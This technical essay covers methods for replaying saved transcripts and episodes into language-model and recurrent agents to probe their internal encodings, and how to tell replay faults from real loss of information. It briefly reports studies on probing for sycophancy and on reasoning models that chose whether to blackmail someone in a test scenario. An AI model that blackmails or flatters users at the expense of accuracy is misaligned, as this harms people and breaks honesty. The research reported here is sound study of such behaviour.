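A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as a command to run a program, and receives the result as text. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as one that chooses each action based on its full history of observations, actions and rewards. That history is usually a transcript, which a researcher can save and feed to the model again.

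If the model receives exactly the same transcript, its activations are the same apart from rounding differences. Problems arise when a transcript looks complete but differs from what the model received while it was acting.

### Why the exact transcript is enough

Most language models are transformers, a kind of attention-based network. Their activations and cached keys and values at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it.

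Those tokens include both the text the model was given and the text it wrote, so a replay can compute in one pass the same activations that the model computed one token at a time in the live run.

Random sampling is less of an obstacle in language-model agents than in the Dreamer agents, which sample part of their memory. A language model usually samples each token from its output probabilities, but this affects later activations only through the token selected. The transcript contains that token, so the researcher doesn't need to save any random numbers or hidden state.

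Saving the tokens is safer than saving only the text they spell. A model might write "unhappy" as two tokens, "un" and "happy", while the program that converts saved text back into tokens produces only one. The model then receives a different sequence for the same word, and every later token shifts one position earlier.

### Transcripts that only look complete

Many agents write out their reasoning before each action, and the program that runs them often removes this reasoning from the history afterwards. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes keeping the reasoning in the history as non-standard.

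Suppose an agent takes ten actions and reasons before each one. When it chooses the fifth action, its context contains the reasoning for that action but not for the first four. A single pass over the transcript gives the model too much text if the transcript includes all the reasoning, and too little if it includes none. An exact replay takes ten passes, each with the context the agent had for that action. If nobody saved the reasoning, the researcher can't restore the original activations by letting the model reason again, because it will probably write something different.

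Summaries cause a similar problem. When a transcript becomes too long for the model, the program may drop the older part or replace it with a summary. From then on, a replay of the full transcript includes text that the agent no longer had. If the summary left out a file's name, a probe could decode that name in the replay but not in the live run, so the replay would overstate what the agent remembered. Replaying a shortened transcript when the agent had the full one would understate it.

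A replay can also change the template, the set of markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found a case of this in agent transcripts. When their evaluation software reloaded saved messages, it added tags to those from GPT-5.2, visible only in the raw data sent to the model. When asked whether it had written the messages, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue, and removing them substantially changed how often it claimed to be the author. The experiment measured the model's answers, so it is unknown how much the tags would affect a probe.

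Tool results can stop matching the model's commands if the model writes new ones during the replay. Suppose a coding agent originally edited a file and then ran the tests, but in the replay it lists the directory first. If the program returns recorded results in order, the model receives the result of the edit when it asks for the directory listing, and every later result arrives one command too early. Executing the new commands avoids this mismatch but produces a new live run. Rerunning only the recorded commands can also fail, because files and web pages may have changed. The researcher can avoid these problems by supplying the recorded commands with their recorded results and having the model write nothing.

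These points about summaries and tool results come from reasoning about how the network works, not from probe experiments. The *Callo* measurements on edited coding transcripts support them indirectly, because editing earlier text changed the stored keys and values in every layer above the lowest.

### Maps and plans before and after reasoning

Arghal and colleagues decoded the same features from a model before and after it reasoned, which gives an idea of how much missing reasoning could matter. The model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square in grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells. Its prompt contained the whole grid as text, and it chose one move at a time.

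The agent's moves were less accurate in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. The agent also reacted to objects irrelevant to its goal. In grids with a useless key, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes to decode a map by predicting the contents of each cell from the activations at three template tokens. A nonlinear probe was right for about 70% of cells. In the 11 by 11 grids, it was right for 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded positions of the agent and the goal were, on average, less than two steps from the true ones, even in the largest grids. The probe was much worse at finding walls.

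Of the agent's moves that were mistakes on the true grid, 57.9% would have been correct on the decoded map, which suggests that an inaccurate internal map caused some of the errors. But the agent's moves overall were optimal more often on the true grid (about 87%) than on the decoded map (82.5%), so the agent must also use information that the probe misses.

For plans, the researchers trained a decoder on 3,000 runs to predict the next ten moves at once, so it could not work out later moves from its own earlier predictions. They scored it by how often the first N moves were all correct.

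| Decoded feature | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the cells | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Next move (25% by guessing) | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| Next five moves (0.1% by guessing) | 7.3% correct | Lower |
| Distance to the goal, nonlinear probe | Off by 3.2 steps on average | Off by 2.7 steps on average |

After the model reasoned, its next move became easier to decode, while the map and the longer plans became harder. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model reorganises its information around choosing a move. They also note that the model has usually chosen a move by the end of its reasoning, so the decoder may be picking up a decision that the reasoning text already states.

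A replay without the reasoning would therefore probably make the next move harder to decode and the map easier to decode. The study didn't test this, because it recorded the agent only while it was acting. Its two sets of activations also come from different places in the text, so the differences in the table are only a rough guide to what a replay would lose.

A low score at one token also means less in a transformer than in a recurrent agent. The hidden state is all a recurrent agent has of the past, but a transformer can attend to the original grid again at every later token. This fits an experiment in the same study, in which the researchers replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, and replacing them in all layers changed it only at the tokens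 that describe the grid or at the one just before the answer. The decoded map may therefore be a by-product that the model doesn't use to choose its move.

This agent hardly needs memory, because every prompt shows it the whole grid. Arghal and colleagues also tried hiding the cells the agent hadn't yet seen and giving it a history of its moves. GPT-OSS-20B then retraced its steps needlessly and ran into walls, and adding its past reasoning to the history didn't help. GPT-5.1-Thinking also backtracked and headed for known dead ends. The researchers left this version for later work, so the study doesn't show how well an encoding survives when the agent has to remember its surroundings.

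### Probes on text that somebody else wrote

Researchers who probe language models often use text that the model didn't write in the situation of interest. According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), the training data for probes that monitor deployed models is almost always synthetic. Logs from other agents are also convenient, and Fujikawa and colleagues took some of their recorded episodes from published attempts at customer-service and software-repair tasks.

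For some features, it makes little difference which model wrote the text. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations. They used five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. They trained each probe on its own model's answers, then tested it on answers from the other four.

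The performance measure was AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen invented item higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes' AUC on other models' answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of their AUC on their own model's answers. In the reverse test, a probe for the Mistral model did about as well after training on Llama's answers as after training on Mistral's own.

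The kind of text mattered more than its author. Probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers did, even though the same model wrote both kinds. In the comparison between authors, however, the probes included small trained changes to the model's weights, so a linear probe on an unmodified model might not transfer as well.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) report in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* that probes trained only on synthetic reasoning also worked on reasoning the model had generated itself. They compress the model's hidden states into 128 numbers and use these to predict behaviour such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

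We can't learn much from these results about an agent's own plans or goals. A probe can detect a made-up court case in anyone's text because the case is fictitious no matter who wrote about it. But a plan belongs to a particular agent, and another author's text may follow a different plan.

The model's own uncertainty seems to depend more on who wrote the text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) studied two related features of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, surprise and entropy. Surprise is how unlikely the model had considered the token it then received, and entropy is how uncertain the model is about the next token. The researchers grouped the activations by each feature's value and averaged each group to find the directions in which the activations changed as the feature increased.

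They did this for conversations in which the model had written the assistant's messages itself and for conversations in which the much smaller Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct had written them. The two directions were nearly at right angles. A linear probe trained on the smaller model's messages would therefore probably do badly on the larger model's own, although the researchers didn't test one.

The information seems to remain. For most of the features, the averages changed direction but kept a similar arrangement relative to each other, so a newly trained probe should still be able to decode those features. Differences in style or quality between the two models' messages may explain part of the change.

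### How a model processes its own words

Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that models are more certain about the next token when they process their own text. They gave five models each other's answers to the same 20 questions. Every model had lower next-token entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. In models with about 70 billion parameters, the gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats. For comparison, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats.

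Models with about 2 billion parameters showed almost no gap, and the base version of Llama, which had not been trained to act as an assistant, showed none. A replay test on a small or base model might therefore miss an effect that occurs in the larger assistants people use as agents. In the trained Llama model, entropy also depended on the template and was lowest when the text appeared as the assistant's message, so pasting a transcript into a user's message can change the result even if every word is the same.

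The model's own text consists of tokens it considered likely, and unsurprising tokens tend to make its next prediction more certain, so this certainty doesn't necessarily mean that the model recognises itself as the author. When Asvin G. and Lindsey pushed the activations toward higher surprise, entropy rose, which supports this explanation.

In another experiment, the same words had different effects depending on whether they matched what the model was about to write. Given a prompt such as "Think of a food", the model tends to settle on one food before it writes anything. When the researchers made the answer begin with "Haggis is", the rest of the answer had higher entropy than when the same words followed "Describe haggis". The same was true for all eight topics they tried. The inserted words came from the model's own answers to the more specific prompts, so text the model wrote for one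 prompt can still conflict with what it was about to write for another.

The model's memory still held the topic it had originally settled on. The researchers asked the model whether someone else had written the start of its answer. Before it replied, they replaced the keys and values stored for the user's prompt with those from the matching specific prompt. For the five topics they tested this way, the model mostly stopped reporting inserted text. For all eight topics, the reverse change made it report an insertion that hadn't happened. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that models compare the text produced in their name with their earlier intentions.

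This could make a correct probe look wrong, as with the corridor agent's next turn. If the model was going to write about pizza but the researcher shows it a transcript about haggis, a probe that correctly decodes "pizza" from the prompt is scored as wrong.

All of these results come from ordinary questions and conversations. An agent's transcript also contains long stretches of tool output that the model did not write, and Asvin G. and Lindsey say they don't know how the effect behaves when tool output alternates with the model's own text.

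### Evidence from agent transcripts

The evidence from agents is about what models say and do, not their activations. Wang and colleagues asked models whether they had written the assistant's messages in several kinds of transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 was good at distinguishing its own messages from those of others in transcripts of software repairs, but close to chance in ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost everything in the software transcripts, including most of its own successful attempts, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini more readily claimed attempts that had succeeded. So a model's answer is a poor test of whether a transcript is foreign to it.

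*Know Thyself?* (2025) found even weaker recognition in isolated texts. Ten models answered at close to chance when asked which of them had written a text. A model might still process its own text differently without being able to report it. In their simpler tests, which used questions about preferences, Wang and colleagues inserted the opposite of Claude Opus 4.5's usual answer. The model often returned to its usual answer, even when it didn't identify the insertion. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's activations, rather than its answers, to classify text as the model's own or a human's.

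Foreign text can also have less influence on what a model does next. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave four reasoning models a scenario in which they could blackmail somebody, then inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail into the models' reasoning. These sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's reasoning in a different run, and all three kinds changed the rate of blackmail only slightly. The effects were much larger when the researchers selected sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that exact point.

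The sentences most relevant to replay, those from the same model's other runs, had no visible effect on the nearby reasoning in 27.6% of cases, compared with 26.1% for sentences from other models and 11.4% for sentences generated on the spot. A test transcript assembled from an agent's messages in several different runs may therefore be no closer to a live run than another agent's transcript.

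## How can one tell an encoding lost in replay from one that was never there?

A probe can fail during a replay because the network never encoded the variable, because the replay removed the encoding or changed its format, or because the researcher scored the probe against the wrong answers. Telling these causes apart requires a series of comparisons that starts from a live run and changes one thing at a time. Researchers have used most of these comparisons individually, on artificial agents or in neuroscience, but nobody appears to have run the whole series on one agent.

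### Begin with a live run and its exact replay

The first step is to train the probe on live episodes and test it on other live episodes from the same agent. If the probe does no better than guessing, the replay didn't cause the failure. The network might still contain the information, because a linear probe can miss a code that requires nonlinear decoding, and the grid-cell code may be one.

It helps to know what the same probe scores when the encoding is absent, and early checkpoints of the agent give a rough estimate. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* tested probes on checkpoints taken every million steps over the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could decode a checkpoint's plan, the more that checkpoint benefited from thinking steps. Scores on the earliest checkpoints therefore indicate how well a probe can do before the agent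 has learned to plan. The estimate is rough because an early checkpoint also behaves differently, which changes the labels.

The second step is to replay one of the live episodes with exactly the same inputs and settings, and compare the hidden states with the live ones at each step. Any difference beyond rounding means the replay code has a fault, which may itself lower the probe's score.

A procedural fault can easily pass for a real effect, as Han and Qu (2026) found in *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap*. They studied World Machine, a time-series model that doesn't act. During training it stores a state for every position in a sequence, and afterwards it has to rebuild these states from zero. Han and Qu measured the distance between the rebuilt and stored states. About 90% of that distance came from a mismatch in the weights. The training program had written the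 stored states with its final weights, then loaded an earlier set that had scored better in validation.

The mismatch was easy to confirm at the first position after the start, where the model's design guarantees that the stored and rebuilt states agree if the weights are the same. In one training run, the distance between the two states there was 0.000006 with the matching weights and 0.10 with the reloaded ones.

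Probe scores would not have revealed the problem. Han and Qu fitted a new linear probe to each set of states. In the same training run, the probes explained 90.4% of the variance with the reloaded weights and 90.8% with the matching ones, although the average distance differed elevenfold. The study covers only two runs on a toy problem, both less accurate than the published model, so the 90% figure may not hold elsewhere. The result is still a good reason to compare hidden states before probe scores.

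### What to measure at each step

Let h(t) be the hidden state in the live run and h′(t) the one in the replay. A convenient measure of the distance between them is

D(t) = ‖h′(t) − h(t)‖ / S(t)

where S(t) is the typical distance between the hidden states of two unrelated live episodes at step t. D is 0 in an exact replay. If D is about 1, the replayed state is no closer to its original than to a state from some other episode.

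The comparison has to pair each replayed state with its original. Han and Qu's main measure instead compares two whole populations of states and ignores which state belongs to which sequence. If two episodes have the values 1 and −1 in the live run but −1 and 1 in the replay, the populations are identical even though both episodes are wrong. When Han and Qu compared the states in pairs, matching the weights reduced the typical difference from 0.36 to 0.14 in one run and from 0.43 to 0.16 in the other, a reduction of a little over 60% rather than 90%.

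A small D doesn't guarantee that an encoding is intact. Suppose a hidden state has 512 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1. Two unrelated states are then about 32 apart. If one of the numbers stores the goal as 1 or −1, a replay that reverses only the goal moves the state by 2, so D is only 0.06. It therefore helps to record how far the probe's output moves as well.

A foreign trajectory has no live original, so D is undefined. A researcher can instead measure the distance from each replayed state to the nearest state in a large collection of live ones, then do the same for the states in a new live episode. If the replayed states are much further from the collection than the new live states are, the recording has put the network into states unlike those it reaches live.

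The second measure is disagreement, the share of steps at which the agent's preferred action differs from the recorded one. If the agent samples its actions, some disagreement occurs even in a live run. An agent that gives its preferred action a probability of 0.9 disagrees with its own recording 10% of the time. If its disagreement is 40% on another actor's trajectory, about 30 points come from the change of actor. Disagreement identifies the steps where the recorded actor's behaviour is a poor guide to the agent's plans, but it doesn't mean an encoding is damaged.

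The third measure is how the probe's score changes with the number of steps since the start. If the score begins low and then recovers, this suggests that the network started in the wrong state and gradually forgot it. If the score declines throughout the episode, this suggests an accumulating error, as when a position estimate leaves out some movements.

How long the dip after a wrong start lasts depends partly on how the network was trained. *Tuning the burn-in phase in training recurrent neural networks improves their performance* (2026) compared networks whose state starts at zero. When training penalised the errors from this start in the first few outputs, the networks learned to forget their starting state quickly but lost long-term accuracy. They would probably also recover quickly from a reset during replay, but they would retain less history in a live run.

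Probe scores from replayed and live runs are comparable only at the same step number. Taufeeque and colleagues left out the first five steps of every episode when they trained and tested their Sokoban probes, because the plan is still forming then. If a researcher resets the memory before every frame, every activation comes from a first step. A researcher who compared the resulting score with one that excludes the first five steps would blame the replay for a weakness that live runs also have at the start.

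### Changing one condition at a time

Once the exact replay matches, the researcher can alter it. Each test in the table starts again from the exact replay, so the changes don't accumulate.

| Change | What stays the same | What a lower score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the action input | The observations and the starting state | The encoding depends on the agent's movements or on its memory of them |
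| Reset the hidden state once, in mid-episode | All later inputs | The encoding depends on what happened before the reset |
| Rebuild the state at every step from the last k inputs | The recent inputs | The encoding depends on inputs more than k steps old |
| Substitute a foreign trajectory, with its own actions | A coherent sequence of events | An unfamiliar history, a conflict with the agent's policy, or wrong labels |
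| Shuffle the frames | The set of pictures | The encoding depends on their order |

The researcher can make each of the first two changes with zeros or, more mildly, with values from another episode. The network may never have received zeros in place of actions during training, so a lower score could come from the unfamiliar input. Actions from another of the agent's episodes avoid this problem because they are familiar and only their match with the observations is wrong. If both versions lower the score, the encoding probably depends on the actions. If only the zeros lower it, the network may be responding badly to an unusual input. For the same reason, the researcher can replace the hidden state with zeros and then with one saved at the same step of a different live episode.

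Cutting the history to the last k steps is most useful when done for several values of k. Wijmans and colleagues did this for navigation performance, which levelled off at about a thousand steps. Plotting probe performance against k would show how far back the network's evidence about a particular variable goes. A goal cue from the first step should make probe performance jump once k is large enough to include it, while a position estimate should improve gradually.

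Sometimes no single change lowers the score because the network has two sources for the same information. For example, it might be able to estimate position from either landmarks or the action input. Only a replay that removes both would show how much the network needs them, so pairs of changes are worth testing after the single ones.

A lower score on a foreign trajectory could come from the unfamiliar history or from the conflict with the agent's policy, as with the copied route in the maze with the pink wall. One way to separate the two is to sort the recordings by how often the actor departed from what the agent would have done. If the score is low even on recordings where they mostly agreed, the unfamiliar history is the more likely cause. Another way is to replace a growing share of the agent's choices with random ones, as Lambrechts and colleagues did.

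The shuffled frames also test the live result. If a probe scores as well on shuffled frames as on ordered ones, the current frame is enough to predict the variable, and the agent may never have held it in memory.

### The four-cell probe test

When a probe trained on live activations fails on a replay, the next step is to train a new probe on the replayed activations. A full comparison tests each probe on both live and replayed episodes, giving four results. The training and test episodes are different, and the replay is an altered one, since an exact replay would make all four results identical.

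These invented figures are for a probe that decodes which of two sides the goal is on, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | No change | Changed format | Lost information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Live | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Live | Replay | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Replay | Replay | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Replay | Live | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

In the last two columns, the live probe's score drops from 0.85 to 0.55. If the refitted probe reaches 0.83, nearly all the information is still there in another format. If it reaches only 0.56, the information is gone, at least for that kind of probe.

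A replay can change an encoding's format simply by shifting the network's activity. Suppose activity along one direction is 2 when the goal is north and 0 when it is south, so the live probe uses 1 as its threshold. If a replay raises all activity by 2, the values become 4 and 2. The live probe then classifies every goal as north and is right half the time, although the two goals are as distinct as before. Refitting only the threshold would fix this, so it is sensible to try that before refitting the whole probe.

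The fourth cell shows whether the two formats have anything in common. A network might store the goal strongly in one direction and weakly in another, and a replay might scramble only the strong one. The live probe, which relies mostly on the strong direction, would then fail on the replay. The probe trained on the replay would rely on the weak direction and might work in both conditions.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for context-dependent changes in neural encoding in naturalistic experiments*, combine the four cells into one number, the symmetric decoding divergence. With "Acc(live → replay)" for the accuracy of a probe trained on live activations and tested on replayed ones, it is

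SD = ½ [ Acc(live → live) + Acc(replay → replay) − Acc(live → replay) − Acc(replay → live) ]

SD should be close to zero if the encoding is the same in both conditions. It is 0.01 in the "no change" column, 0.28 for the changed format and 0.16 for the lost information. A large SD therefore shows that the encoding differs between conditions, but not whether it changed format or was lost. To tell which, the researcher still has to check the refitted probe's score on the replay.

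Chen and colleagues applied the test to mice in a T-shaped maze. The mice either performed a memory task for water or roamed freely, while electrodes recorded from 38 to 104 neurons in the prefrontal cortex. Decoders predicted which of three sections of the maze the mouse was in. Across 12 sessions, their accuracy ranged from 56% to 84% within a context and from 35% to 78% across contexts. In one session, accuracy fell from 61% within contexts to 35% across them, barely above the 33% expected from guessing.

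The mice controlled their own movements in both contexts, so an encoding can change format without any replay. *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* reports a similar effect in people. Decoders for cities in a game often worked better when trained on data from the game than on data from an earlier memory task. Before attributing a format change to replay, a researcher should run the same test on two groups of live episodes, such as those with short and long routes.

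The test can also make results look more certain than they are. Neighbouring time steps are so similar that 1,200 of them might contain only as much evidence as 100 independent ones. For a probe that is right 85% of the time, the standard error is 0.010 with 1,200 independent steps but 0.036 with 100. Chen and colleagues corrected by the same factor of 12, based on what they knew about the recordings, and found a significant change in 11 of the 12 sessions. With no correction, all 12 were significant, some overwhelmingly. With a stricter correction estimated from the data, only one was. The effect had the same direction in every session, but its statistical strength depended heavily on the correction. In an artificial agent, researchers can largely avoid the problem by running more episodes and treating each as a single observation.

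An encoding may also appear late in the replay. If a reset delays the goal signal by ten steps, a probe trained on step 20 of live runs would fail at step 20 of the replay and succeed at step 30. *Hierarchical and Context-Dependent Encoding of Actions* uses a method that would detect this delay. It trains a separate decoder for each tenth of a second of brain activity while people intend an action, then tests each decoder at every moment while they observe one. It also trains decoders on observation and tests them on intention. In a table of scores for every pair of training and test times, a delay shows up as a band of high scores shifted off the diagonal.

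If the refitted probe also fails, decoding a second variable can show whether the recordings are usable. *Prefrontal cortical plasticity during learning of cognitive tasks* reports that the location of a stimulus could be decoded during both an active task and passive viewing. Accuracy for decoding whether the second stimulus matched the first was 0.58 to 0.67 in the active task but 0.50 to 0.53 in passive viewing. Poor recordings can't explain this difference, because location remained decodable. The most likely explanation is that the brain made the comparison mainly when the task required it. However, matching and nonmatching stimuli came in blocks early in training, so some of the active result may reflect anticipation.

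### When the labels belong to somebody else

All four cells assume that the labels are correct. The recording usually supplies correct labels for facts about the world, such as the goal's side, but it may not for a plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* could label the Sokoban agent's plan only after the agent's whole episode had been observed. When the replayed trajectory comes from another player, the same procedure produces labels that describe that player's future moves.

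An intact plan can then get a very poor score. Suppose a probe decodes the agent's next turn, left or right, with accuracy p, and the recorded actor makes the turn that the agent would have made in a share q of cases. If the probe's errors are unrelated to these disagreements, its score against the recorded turns is

pq + (1−p)(1−q)

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the score is 0.58, which looks like a nearly lost encoding. With q = 0.2, it is 0.26. A score well below chance is a strong sign of label error, because a probe would score at chance if the encoding were lost.

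Refitting the probe doesn't solve this problem and can hide it. A new probe trained on the recorded turns learns to predict what the recorded actor did. If that actor always turns towards the goal and the network encodes the goal's location, the probe can score well by decoding that location, regardless of what the agent was planning to do. The four-cell test is therefore informative only if the labels are correct.

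A researcher can get the right labels by letting the agent finish the episode itself. The researcher runs the replay to some step t, saves the agent's hidden state and the state of the environment, then lets the agent act on its own policy until the episode ends. The agent's behavior from that point supplies the labels for step t. The researcher then restores both saved states and continues the replay to the next step that needs a label.

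If the agent samples its actions, one release isn't enough. When 14 of 20 releases lead to a left turn, the label should be a 70% chance of left, and a probe that predicts "left" shouldn't be marked wrong for the other six. With the limit of 120 steps per level that Taufeeque and colleagues used, releasing a Sokoban agent 20 times from each of 100 steps could take 240,000 steps. Releasing it from every tenth step would cut this to 24,000.

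The labels describe what the agent eventually does, which can differ from its plan at the moment of release. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the network's memory to impose a worse plan and then stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. Labels for the next few moves are therefore more reliable than labels for distant ones. Labels from live runs have the same weakness, so the comparison is fair if both scores cover the same number of future moves.

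Releasing the agent after the replay also tests the encoding without a probe. If the corridor agent replays somebody else's walk, is released at the junction and turns towards the goal 95% of the time, its memory still contains the goal even if the probe can't find it. Failure to turn towards the goal is harder to interpret, because the replay might have disrupted some other part of the network that the agent needs to act.

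Some recordings, such as a video of a person playing, come from an environment that nobody can restart. The network still computes the agent's preferred next action at every step of the replay, but there is no way to obtain labels for a longer plan.

### When the live score is too high

An encoding can also appear to vanish in replay because the live score was misleading. In a live run, position, elapsed time and recent actions tend to be correlated, so a probe for one of them may be decoding another.

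Suppose the corridor agent always walks one cell per step, and its network counts steps but does not track position separately. A position probe would be perfectly accurate in live runs. A researcher then replays a recording in which the walker pauses for five steps in cell 4. At step 9, the network's count is 9 but the walker is still in cell 4, so the probe fails. The researcher might wrongly conclude that replay had destroyed an encoding of position, when the network had encoded only time.

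Agents that have memorised their routes are especially prone to this. Wijmans and colleagues trained one blind navigator in a single house with fixed coordinates. It memorised the shortest paths, and reached every goal in that house but none in a new one. The start, the goal and the step number would nearly determine such an agent's position.

One safeguard is a stricter version of the Sokoban study's baseline probe, which receives the step number and the previous action as well as the current observation. If this probe scores 0.80 on live runs and the probe on the hidden state scores 0.85, memory accounts for at most 0.05 of the live score, and a drop to 0.55 in replay is mostly the loss of a coincidence. (These figures are invented too.)

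A second control pairs the hidden states of one live episode with the positions from another, at the same step numbers. This preserves anything that depends only on elapsed time, so if the probe's score barely changes, the probe was decoding time.

Each control tests a different claim. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) makes this point about four ways of breaking the link between a brain signal and a stimulus, and concludes that none is best in general. Randomly shuffling the time steps of an episode, for example, also destroys the slow drift that most hidden states have. Shifting the series and moving its end to the front keeps the drift but breaks the connection with elapsed time. Neither control would detect the step counter in the corridor, but the exchange between episodes would.

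Slow drift alone can produce many false encodings. *INTENSE* (2026) tested this on simulated brain recordings with 500 signals and 20 behavioural variables. Each signal responded to exactly one variable, so 5% of all signal-variable pairs were true. Statistical tests that treated every time step as independent found most of the true pairs, but only 6% to 13% of the pairs they reported were true, hardly better than picking pairs at random. A search through hundreds of hidden units for one that "encodes" the goal carries the same risk if it uses such tests.

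Testing a probe on conditions it wasn't trained on also helps guard against misreading what it decodes. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* trains decoders for one property of an object, such as its colour, on some combinations of shape and width and tests them on others. Similarly, a researcher could train a probe for an agent's position on episodes with fast walks and test it on slow ones. A probe that had learned to decode time instead of position would fail this test in live runs, before any replay.

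Live and replayed episodes also need the same mix of labels. If the goal is on the north side in 50% of live runs but 80% of recordings, always answering "north" is more accurate on the recordings. Chen and colleagues avoided this by selecting equal numbers of examples for each location. They also analysed movement towards the arms of the maze separately from movement back. Without this separation, the difference between contexts looked more significant in all 12 sessions, probably because the direction of movement also differed between them.

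A variable can pass all these checks and still have little influence on the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe that predicted which box the agent would push next with an F1 score of 74%. When they edited the memory to change the probe's prediction, the agent's behaviour changed to match in only 5.5% of cases. If a replay weakened an encoding like this one, the agent might act much as before.

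### From pattern to conclusion

| Pattern | Most likely explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The live score is no better than the baselines | No encoding that this kind of probe can find | Try a nonlinear probe or other coordinates |
| The exact replay differs from the live run | A fault in the replay code | Find the first step at which the hidden states differ |
| The score is low after a reset and then recovers | A wrong starting state that fades | Start from the saved state |
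| The score declines over time or drops at turns | A missing or incorrect action input | Restore the recorded actions |
| The live probe fails and the refitted probe succeeds | A changed format | See whether the format also changes between groups of live episodes |
| Both probes fail but another variable remains decodable | Lost information, or a feature that the network doesn't compute from these inputs | Release the agent and see whether its behaviour still depends on the variable |
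| The score is below chance, or low only where agent and actor disagree | Wrong labels | Score the probe against the agent's behaviour after release |
| The live score falls when step numbers and actions are matched | An inflated live score | Exchange labels between episodes at the same step |

Several of these explanations can apply to the same drop. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plan probe scores 0.85 in live runs and 0.55 on a foreign trajectory. It scores 0.70 when judged against what the agent does after release, and a probe refitted with those labels scores 0.80. Wrong labels then account for half of the 0.30 drop, and a changed format for another 0.10. The last 0.05 could be lost information, but that is about one standard error if the test contains only as much evidence as 100 independent steps.

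## How can the stimulus be held fixed without losing the agent's history?

There are five main ways to let the agent build its own history while fixing only the part of the input that has to be the same across episodes or agents. They let a researcher avoid much of the work of diagnosing a weak encoding after the recording.

| Design | What it preserves | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
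| Branch from a saved moment of a live run | Everything in memory at that moment | Saved hidden states, and a restorable environment if the agent acts afterwards | The new input may be impossible at that point |
| Let the agent act first, then show a common test stimulus | The agent's own goal, plan and position estimate | Histories differ between agents | The test contradicts what came before it |
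| Burn in on recorded inputs | Whatever the recent inputs determine | Extra steps before each measurement | Anything older is missing |
| Add thinking steps | Plans that follow from the current picture | Timing unlike a live run | No new information arrives |
| Select live moments with matching observations | The complete live state | Many episodes | The moments differ in other ways, or no match exists |

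Nobody appears to have compared all five on one agent, so most of these entries are inferences from how the networks work.

### Branching from a saved moment

Suppose the corridor agent has walked eight cells, choosing its own actions. The researcher saves its hidden state, then shows the agent the junction in one branch and one more hallway cell in the second. Both branches start from the same memory, so any difference in the activations comes from the new observation.

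This makes small effects much easier to measure. Suppose a unit's activity varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 1. Estimating the difference between its responses to two stimuli with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 800 separate episodes for each stimulus. With branches, subtracting one response from the other removes whatever they share. If the remaining difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, 36 episodes are enough to reach the same standard error.

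Storage is rarely a problem for recurrent agents. The blind navigator's memory of 3,072 numbers takes about 12 kilobytes in 32-bit format, so 100,000 saved copies would take about 1.2 gigabytes. If the researcher prescribes everything the network receives after the branch, the researcher needs to save only the hidden state and the last action. If the agent acts in the branches, the researcher also has to restore the environment, including its random number generator.

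Branching works only within one set of weights. A hidden state saved from one checkpoint is generally in the wrong format for another, so each checkpoint has to build its own.

### A common test after a live lead-in

To compare several agents, a researcher can let each one act from the same starting point for, say, 50 steps and then give all of them the same ten observations. Each agent then enters the test with a goal or plan it formed itself.

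A test stimulus can contradict the agent's history. For example, an agent trained only in corridors of ten cells might be shown the junction after walking only four. A probe for the goal should be unaffected, because the agent saw the cue at the start, but a probe for position may fail, because the network's count of cells walked doesn't match the image.

How long such a conflict lasts depends on what the test contains. If an agent has walked to one place and the test shows landmarks from a place 4.5 m away, a network that removes half of its position error at each sighting would still be about 0.6 m off after three sightings. An average over all ten observations would mix the agent's own estimate with the corrected one. If the test contains no landmarks, the network may never resolve the conflict. The switch itself may also cause a response, as the sudden stops did in Solyga and colleagues'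 participants.

It is safer to start the common test only when the agent reaches a place where the test could plausibly begin. As a control, the researcher can save the hidden state at that point and also let the agent continue its own episode. If the probe works on the continuation but fails on the common test, the failure comes from the test rather than the lead-in.

### Where burn-in comes from

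Burn-in comes from research on training recurrent agents with fragments of stored episodes. Kapturowski and colleagues presented one such agent, R2D2 (Recurrent Replay Distributed DQN), in 2019. The training program can start each fragment with the hidden state set to zeros or to a stored value. It can also use burn-in, which means first running the network over some earlier observations without training on them.

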